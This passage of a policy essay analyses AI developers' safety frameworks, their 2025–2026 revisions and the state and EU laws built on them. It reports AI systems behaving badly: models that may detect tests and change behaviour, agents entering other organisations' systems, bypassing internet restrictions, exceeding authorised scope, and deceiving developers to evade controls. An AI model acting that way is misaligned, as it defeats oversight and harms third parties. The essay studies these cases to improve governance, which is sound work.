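A serious objection is that these comparisons tell us little about AI. INPO and FINRA deal with failures that are frequent, easy to count and survivable. A badly run nuclear plant has more emergency shutdowns than a good one, so its peers can see the difference and put pressure on it before anything terrible happens. The most important promises about AI concern events that may not have happened yet, such as a model helping somebody start an epidemic. A year without such an event doesn't show that a company was careful, because a careless company could have been lucky.

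Unlike a reactor, an AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works when a company is keeping secrets, but much less well when the system can do this. Even full access to the model's weights and training logs, he writes, doesn't solve the problem. He presents these conclusions as hypotheses, based on one analyst's ratings of six arrangements. If he is right, an honest company and a thorough auditor could both be wrong about the same model.

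INPO's approach offers a partial answer. It counted emergency shutdowns and other small failures that tend to come before serious ones, rather than meltdowns. AI developers have plenty of comparable failures, including universal attacks on safeguards, agents that enter systems without permission, and tests that staff skipped before a launch. Promises about a company's own behaviour, such as reporting an incident within a week or letting an auditor read the launch records, can also be checked even when a model can recognise a test.

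The difference in competition is harder to answer. No utility could win the whole electricity market by skipping maintenance, while an AI developer may believe that a few months' lead is worth almost anything. The game shows which promises this endangers. If breaking a promise to report incidents gains a company 0.5, with a 25% chance of detection, and discovery would end cooperation for good, a discount factor of 0.33 is enough for the company to keep its promise. For a promise to hold back a model that might win the race, with a temptation of 23, the company needs a discount factor of 0.96. The same two companies could therefore report incidents as promised for years but break a promise to hold back a model the first time it mattered.

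## Revising a framework when keeping it becomes expensive

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise in its safety framework can usually rewrite the framework instead of breaking the promise. Anyone who bases shared practice on company documents therefore needs a way to tell whether a company revised its framework because it learned something or because it wanted to avoid the burden of keeping the promise.

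Some revisions are necessary because the models have changed. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. As Anthropic (2026) points out, they now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, and each new ability has brought new risks.

A rule can also turn out to be badly designed. Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of capability tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), and it extended the interval to six months. Although Anthropic was loosening a rule it had just broken, it reported the lapse itself and explained that the short cycle had pushed staff to run tests often when they should have been improving them. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques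 for drawing out what a model can do, a flaw that more frequent testing wouldn't have fixed.

### A test for revisions

Outsiders can't read a company's motives, but they can ask five questions about a revision:

- Did the company publish a log of every change, with the old and new wording?
- Did it give a reason for each change that is specific enough to be wrong?
- Did it publish the new text some weeks before it took effect?
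- Did somebody outside the company review the change and publish an opinion?
- Was a model that would have breached the old rule awaiting release?

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and they argue that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation. For example, Google DeepMind's clause on updating its safety cases no longer lists the evidence that would count, and readers can't tell why from the new wording.

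Timing is probably the most important of the five, because a well-run company can satisfy the other four and still raise a threshold so that its next product doesn't cross it. It would help if stricter rules applied at once but looser ones applied only to models whose training starts after the company publishes the change. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, finds in April that it crosses a threshold, and raises the threshold in May. The old threshold would still govern that model. If the old rule was a mistake, an outside reviewer could grant a published exemption. Outsiders often won't know which models are awaiting release, so an embedded evaluator would have to confirm that the company applied the right rule to each one.

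### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has caused the most argument of any revision. The table compares it with the version it replaced, using the text Anthropic published for each.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Equivalent interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | No general duty to pause; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
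| Theft of weights by states | Protection required once a model dramatically speeds up AI development | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold: two years of AI progress in one year |
| Public account of risk | Summaries of reports when a model comes out | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some internal models |
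| Notice of changes | Published before they take effect | Published before or on the day they take effect |

Version 2.2 also put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first part includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is a fairly easy goal to meet but, to its credit, the company replaced that one with more detailed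 goals for the projects themselves.

The duty to delay now applies only to models above the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Under a separate clause, if a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

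Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would alert governments and other companies, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available before it ended. Meanwhile, politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for later thresholds on its own. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

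In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report a further reason for the rewrite from Holden Karnofsky, who led it. Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed a high threshold, because crossing one could force a very burdensome response. This is perhaps the most persuasive of the reasons, but it equally supports keeping the required response and letting somebody else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

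### The critics' reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. thezvi treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Anthropic can answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that version 2.2 had a footnote about competitors. Under that footnote, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

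That footnote weakens the charge that Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise, but it doesn't make the two versions equivalent. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals were careless. For future safeguards, it now starts from a weaker position and strengthens it if rivals are careful or far behind. The company had to announce an exception if it wanted to proceed under the old policy, but it can usually proceed by default under the new one.

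Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They still think it makes a company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also doubt that disclosing unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would cause as much alarm as a pause. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep.

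The argument from honesty has merit, but even a doubtful promise is useful because a company that breaks it has to do so in public and explain why, with a particular model at stake. Anthropic avoided this by dropping the promise early. On the question of timing, however, early revision counts in Anthropic's favor, and the company says it acted before reaching the higher thresholds.

Anthropic was close to one of the lower thresholds when it revised its framework. On 10 February, it wrote that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Under version 2.2, failing to rule it out would have counted as crossing, and Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. This probably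 saved little work, since Anthropic had just published a report on much the same risk for Opus 4.6. Still, someone who read only the new text wouldn't know how close the old rule had come to applying.

Here is how that revision compares with four others in the change log that Anthropic keeps.

| Revision | Change | Reason given | Model close to the old rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Specific, with an admission of lateness | None known |
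| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Specific: few such staff, and misuse by users is the likelier danger | Yes; Anthropic put that standard into force the same month |
| 3.0, February 2026 | General duty to pause removed | Detailed for the main changes | Nearly, for the lower research threshold |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Brief: to fit the threat better | Yes, on a literal reading; Opus 4.7 was already out |
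| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold not crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown in progress | Detailed | None known |

Anthropic does well at giving reasons for its revisions and logging them, although the entry for version 3.0 only describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation that doesn't mention the weaker rule on notice. Anthropic does badly on advance notice, since it logged all five revisions on the day they took effect. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body, but the log contains no published outside review of any revision.

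The May 2025 change is the clearest example of bad timing. The reasoning behind it may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

The July 2026 change matters more than its technical wording suggests, because mandatory outside review of Risk Reports and both duties to delay depend on the research threshold. Whenever Anthropic redefines that threshold, it also changes when those duties begin, and it has done so twice since February. Other changes made the framework stricter. In April the company gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers, and in July it promised to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports. But the July revision also reduced the number of staff who must receive the complete text, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200. Because one revision can tighten some clauses and loosen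 others, a verdict on the whole document isn't much use.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The competitor clause was the more serious change. The new rule for high-risk models was a smaller change than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous but well-protected model could already qualify for release.

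OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as more sharply focused, with stronger requirements. Critics partly agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new text clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a category whose top level described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests. It argued that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi replied that society's need to respond to persuasive AI doesn't excuse the developer from responding too. A similar category, harmful manipulation, appeared in the compliance document that OpenAI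 published in May 2026, which also has a section on how the company updates the framework and approves changes. So a company can drop a category from its voluntary framework and later find that regulators want it covered.

OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the clause's conditions, such as staying more protective than the rival, and whether the rival's model is similar. OpenAI may know little about the safeguards on the rival's model, especially in the first days after release, when the commercial pressure to respond is greatest.

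The framework has been due for a rework since August 2026, and the separate safety reviews that OpenAI required by November tighten it. The future of the competitor clause is a harder question now that OpenAI has released a model it classes as Critical. A rival with the same clause could cite that release as justification.

### When companies did bear a cost

In 2026 both companies stopped work they wanted to do, although the revisions make promises look easy to escape. Those decisions are better evidence of how much a framework constrains a company than its wording is, if the framework caused them.

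OpenAI's safety framework probably did shape the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. This sequence fits the framework well, because OpenAI acted before it had proof and Critical is the only level at which its rules restrict development as well as release. But the release came less than four weeks after the warning, so the framework seems to have affected how OpenAI released Astra more than whether it did. Selling an unrestricted hacking tool would also have been bad for business,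 so OpenAI might have done the same without a framework.

An incident explains the August training pause better than the framework does. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it lifted on 28 August. The pause came shortly after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems. The framework had contained the same rules before the attack, when the training was going ahead. Late in September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. That promise resembles a halting rule, but OpenAI wrote it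 after the incident and didn't say how it would measure confidence.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's framework could support this decision, since a model that exceeds its instructions is hard to call safe, but it doesn't clearly require it, because it sets no threshold for loss of control. Public pressure was also high after the earlier incidents, and business customers don't want an agent that ignores limits. These reasons all favoured shelving the model, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted.

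Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed in August that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after its models entered other organisations' systems during tests. The Responsible Scaling Policy can't be the main explanation, because Anthropic had removed cyber operations from it in February and it no longer included a general duty to pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic had only clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

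Anthropic paused without the pledge, but this does not show that the pledge was unnecessary, because it covered a different situation. It would have required a pause when a model became too capable for the existing safeguards, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. Apart from the handling of Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, the pauses of 2026 followed visible failures, and the August ones lasted weeks. They are good evidence that a leading developer can survive a short halt, but much weaker evidence about whether it would hold back a finished model for a year.

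Internal records could show whether the framework or outside pressure led staff to propose a pause. The framework deserves the credit if staff proposed the pause on the day a test crossed a threshold and cited the relevant clause, but not if they first proposed it after a call from a journalist or a large customer. An embedded evaluator could check and publish the order of events without revealing anything about the model.

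### The case for "we will if others do"

A pause costs less when rivals pause too, and this is the basis of the argument for conditional commitments. Anthropic's version runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer stops alone, the others carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The careful developer then loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to benefit the public.
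4. Stopping alone can therefore leave the world less safe than carrying on.
5. A promise to stop if others do avoids this loss and gives rivals a reason to make the same promise.

The risk clearly depends on what all developers do. Whether a lone pause achieves anything depends on how far ahead the company is. If its closest rival is a year behind, a six-month pause delays the most dangerous models by six months. Anthropic accepts this, so it still promises to delay when it has a clear lead.

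The claim about lost influence is weaker. Every developer can believe that the world needs it at the front, and none is a neutral judge of that. A company that stops training for a few months keeps its staff, money and existing models, and can use them all for safety research. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and conclude from it that a company that believes only joint action will work should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

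The promise to match others also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models can show that the risk is contained. Suppose there are five competitors, and each has an 80% chance of meeting that standard independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%. Anthropic has no duty to match the rest if even one company is careless, or is careful but keeps its evidence private. If several developers adopt the same wording, each may also wait for the others to go first.

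Conditional promises can also weaken together. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each argues that its release is tolerable because it adds only 10% to the existing risk. Each company measures its increase from a level that earlier releases have already raised, so the total risk ends up 61% higher even if every company keeps its promises.

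A drafter can limit the damage by measuring every increase from the same fixed date and setting a minimum that competitors' behaviour cannot lower. Anthropic's promise to keep its present protections against chemical and biological misuse is one such minimum. Version 3.0 of its framework also requires the board and the Trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Approval by someone outside the company would be better, because when a company is falling behind, its board feels the same pressure as its managers.

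Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offers a partial answer. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman's promise to match him solved the problem of who goes first, at least for a measure that places little burden on companies and that outsiders can observe. But OpenAI's programme turned out narrower, so a promise to match needs terms precise enough to compare.

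Amodei relies on coordination to slow development and doesn't ask any company to slow down alone. If he is right that a single company backing out can endanger the public, a promise to slow down only if others do fails when it matters most, because one developer's refusal releases all the others from their promises. The companies could agree on better triggers, but they can't force a holdout to join.

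## Turning company practice into law

A law can bind a developer that refuses to join voluntary commitments. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly built on documents that companies already had. A voluntary framework can now gain legal force in four ways. A statute can require a company to follow its own framework, or a code can give the company a way to show that it complies with a broader law. A legislature can require an outside audit, and a court can treat a public safety promise like any other claim a business makes.

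### The duty to follow a framework

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally.

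The law firm Davis Polk points out that the rule requires a company to carry out the practices it describes, not just disclose them. A company that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million per violation under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine. The same fine applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance. A company may still rewrite its framework at any time. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could loosen a clause weeks before telling the public.

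The first accusation came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this classification required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards apply only when a model can also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one couldn't. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and called its framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous.

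The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no public case under SB 53 over a company's failure to follow its framework.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap in California's SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which is closer to what the agents did. But it applies only outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic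 risk. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It had opposed the state's first AI safety bill and had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state amended it in March to bring it closer to California's law, SB 53. The state cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so the law can become more specific without a new vote. SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power over the contents of frameworks.

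### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to show compliance, and its Safety and Security chapter covers companies' safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but it has the same duties under the Act and has to show compliance some other way.

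A signatory gives its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and reports on a model's risks before releasing it in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require safeguards and order a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

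The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any fine or formal proceedings against a frontier developer under these powers, but four months is too short to conclude much. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took about two years to fine X after opening its case.

### One threshold in three texts

Capability thresholds are a good example of what happens to a company's clause when lawmakers adopt it. The table traces the idea from OpenAI's High level for biology to Measure 4.1 of the EU code and the second of SB 53's ten subjects.

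| | OpenAI, High for biology | EU code, Measure 4.1 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company | The company, with a justification that the AI Office can read | The company |
| What it must contain | Meaningful help for a novice making a known threat | "Measurable" tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model hasn't reached | Thresholds for judging whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk" |
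| Risks covered | Those the company tracks | At least CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Those in the law's definition of catastrophic risk |
| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | None fixed | Sources other than AI foundation models |
| Doubtful results | Caution, at the company's discretion | A safety margin | No rule |
| After a crossing | Safeguards before release | No going ahead unless the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.2) | Whatever the company's framework says |

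Both legal texts keep the idea of a capability threshold but let each company set its own. Neither is as specific as OpenAI's threshold, which refers to a novice with a basic technical background, so two companies can set different thresholds and both comply.

The EU code is stricter about what a threshold must look like. OpenAI would have to persuade the AI Office that its tests can measure "meaningful" help. Measure 4.1 also requires a tier that the model has not reached. GPT-6 Astra has crossed Critical, the highest cyber level in the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's levels alone would no longer satisfy the measure for this model. OpenAI would need a higher tier in the separate document it wrote for regulators. This rule is useful because a company whose model has passed its highest tier otherwise has no further threshold at which it must do more.

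SB 53 is much less strict about the form of thresholds. It does not require them to be measurable, and multiple tiers are optional. But its definition of catastrophic risk covers smaller disasters than the companies' own definitions do. It starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A threshold designed for the larger disaster could miss one that the law covers, so a company can't safely reuse its old threshold in its California framework without checking it again.

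The law also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's model already gives the same instructions. This exception protects against standards loosening gradually as each new model is compared with the last, and other legislatures could easily copy it.

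Neither the EU code nor SB 53 fully preserves the link between a threshold and a particular safeguard. In OpenAI's framework, reaching the High capability threshold triggers a set of duties. The EU code replaces these with a general test of acceptable risk, and SB 53 lets the company decide how to respond. Companies can therefore invent better safeguards, but they also mostly decide the "then" in an if-then rule, which is its most useful part.

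### Auditors by statute

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), developers with over $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The fines match New York's. But the audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for the requirement to have a framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the delay as time for developers to build compliance programmes that also fit the other states' laws. In the meantime, developers will release many models without a compulsory audit.

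California has begun by regulating AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for independent verification organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as Random Length News explains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills in 2026. Neither seems to require developers to hire an auditor, since Newsom's advisers proposed compulsory audits as a new measure that November. Regulating auditors first makes sense because if a state required audits before there were enough qualified auditors, companies would hire whoever was available, and the state would have little basis for objecting.

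### Old laws and public promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It has often used this power against companies that broke privacy and security promises. In 2020, it accused Zoom of claiming stronger encryption than it provided, and Zoom agreed to improve its security. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order.

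This law applies fairly well to statements of present fact in a safety framework. "We test every model for biological risk before release" is either true or false, and a bank or hospital might choose a supplier because of it. A goal such as "We aim to reduce risk to an acceptable level" is much harder to prove false. The FTC doesn't seem to have filed a public complaint over an AI company's safety framework.

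States have similar laws and have used them. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

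The suit has two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither is a direct claim for SB 53's penalties, although unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would bring penalties of up to $200,000. If the court counted every person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about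 $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation, though an appeals court later reduced the total. Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up related profits, and either order could matter more than the penalties.

Other states are using the same kind of law. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT includes claims of deceptive practices and misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection laws and demanded that it stop the tests involved until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

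Private plaintiffs have a harder time because, since 2004, they have had to show that they lost money or property to sue under California's unfair competition law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under that law in September, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The group claims that OpenAI broke a state law against hacking, and wants an injunction. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it, which makes a loss harder to show. But the case may survive, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed an organisation to count staff time it spent responding to the practice it was challenging.

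Before the 2004 change, the activist Marc Kasky used the same law to sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework that a company uses to win customers. The danger is that companies would respond by promising less.

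### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

A law that punishes a company for departing from its own safety framework could encourage the company to write a vague one. A precise clause is easier to break than a vague one, and a prosecutor can more easily prove the breach. If vagueness has few other drawbacks for the company, its lawyers will advise it to be vague.

Under SB 53, companies mostly control the text of their safety frameworks. The law lists ten subjects but requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" them, so a short paragraph on each might be enough. A company can't leave a subject out, though, because the penalty clause also covers failing to publish a compliant document. Nobody has yet tested in court how little detail a framework can contain and still comply.

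The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports the premise about proof. OpenAI's defence depended on its reading of wording it admitted was ambiguous, and a clause listing the exact conditions for the extra safeguards would have settled the matter quickly. But precision can also protect a company. If it promised a test every six months and has the dated results, it can close an inquiry quickly, without the argument over what was required that a promise to test "as appropriate" would invite.

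The size of the fine matters more than either of these points. Suppose a precise clause in a company's framework carries a 10% chance of a provable breach each year and a vague one carries 1%. With a $1 million fine, vague wording saves the company an average of $90,000 a year, probably less than it pays one engineer. The company might well give that up for a framework that impresses customers and recruits. With a $600 million fine, vague wording saves an average of $54 million a year. Legislators who raise penalties without requiring minimum content would therefore give companies more reason to write vaguely.

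Companies that keep a separate framework for regulators, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, could also put their ambitious promises in the voluntary framework and only promises they are sure of keeping in the regulatory one. General consumer law limits this somewhat, since a misleading promise in either document can count as deceptive.

So the argument holds for SB 53 as written, though the effect is probably modest at current fines. Three remedies are available:

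- **Minimum content.** The law can require every promise to state who acts, on what trigger, how, by when and with what evidence. An official can check this without knowing any biology. But a company can still fill in every field with something undemanding, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty.
- **Review by a regulator.** An agency could reject a framework that is too weak, which would deal with undemanding thresholds directly. It would need staff who understand the models, and a company could later use the approval as a defence when something goes wrong.
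- **Comparison with peers.** A regulator could publish the strongest clause that any developer has adopted on each subject, and require the others to match it or explain in public why they don't. British listed companies have followed a governance code on these terms since the 1990s. SB 53 already has a possible basis for this, because a framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices".

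Peer comparison looks the most promising for setting the level of protection, because the regulator wouldn't have to invent a standard. But a company may hesitate to adopt a strong clause if its rivals will then try to persuade it to drop the clause. Peer comparison also can't help where every company's framework has the same gap. Minimum content requirements are easy enough to add in any case, and a regulator with few staff could review only the thresholds, since most of the other duties depend on them.

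### Should the state set the baseline?

In September 2026 Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety law. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Some of the ideas he now wanted examined came from that bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A panel of four experts, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield, advised on the recommendations, which he released on 18 November.

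Their central proposal is that the state, and no longer the companies, should set the baseline standards that every AI company must follow. Independent testing would cover training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the other main recommendations:

- The state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning them to companies itself.
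- Developers would have 48 hours, down from 15 days, to report critical safety incidents.
- Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to act.
- The government could limit the use of AI to design AI, and companies would disclose how much computing power they use for it.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

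The recommendations address much of the argument about vagueness, because a company couldn't escape a state standard by rewriting its own document. They would also fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, so it makes sense for the state to consider choosing the auditors itself. But one proposal seems badly designed. The panel would help fund CalCompute, a public computing project, with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors. This would make thorough audits more expensive, when the state should want companies to buy more than the minimum.

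None of this is law yet. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's work on independent evaluation.

The best argument against a state baseline is that nobody knows enough to write a good one. Anthropic could fix its badly designed three-month testing rule by changing its own policy, but if the rule had been in a statute, the company would have had to follow it until the legislature acted. This problem is especially serious for the proposed limit on AI that designs AI, because officials would first need a reliable measure of how much of the design work an AI system is doing, and disclosing computing power would be only a start.

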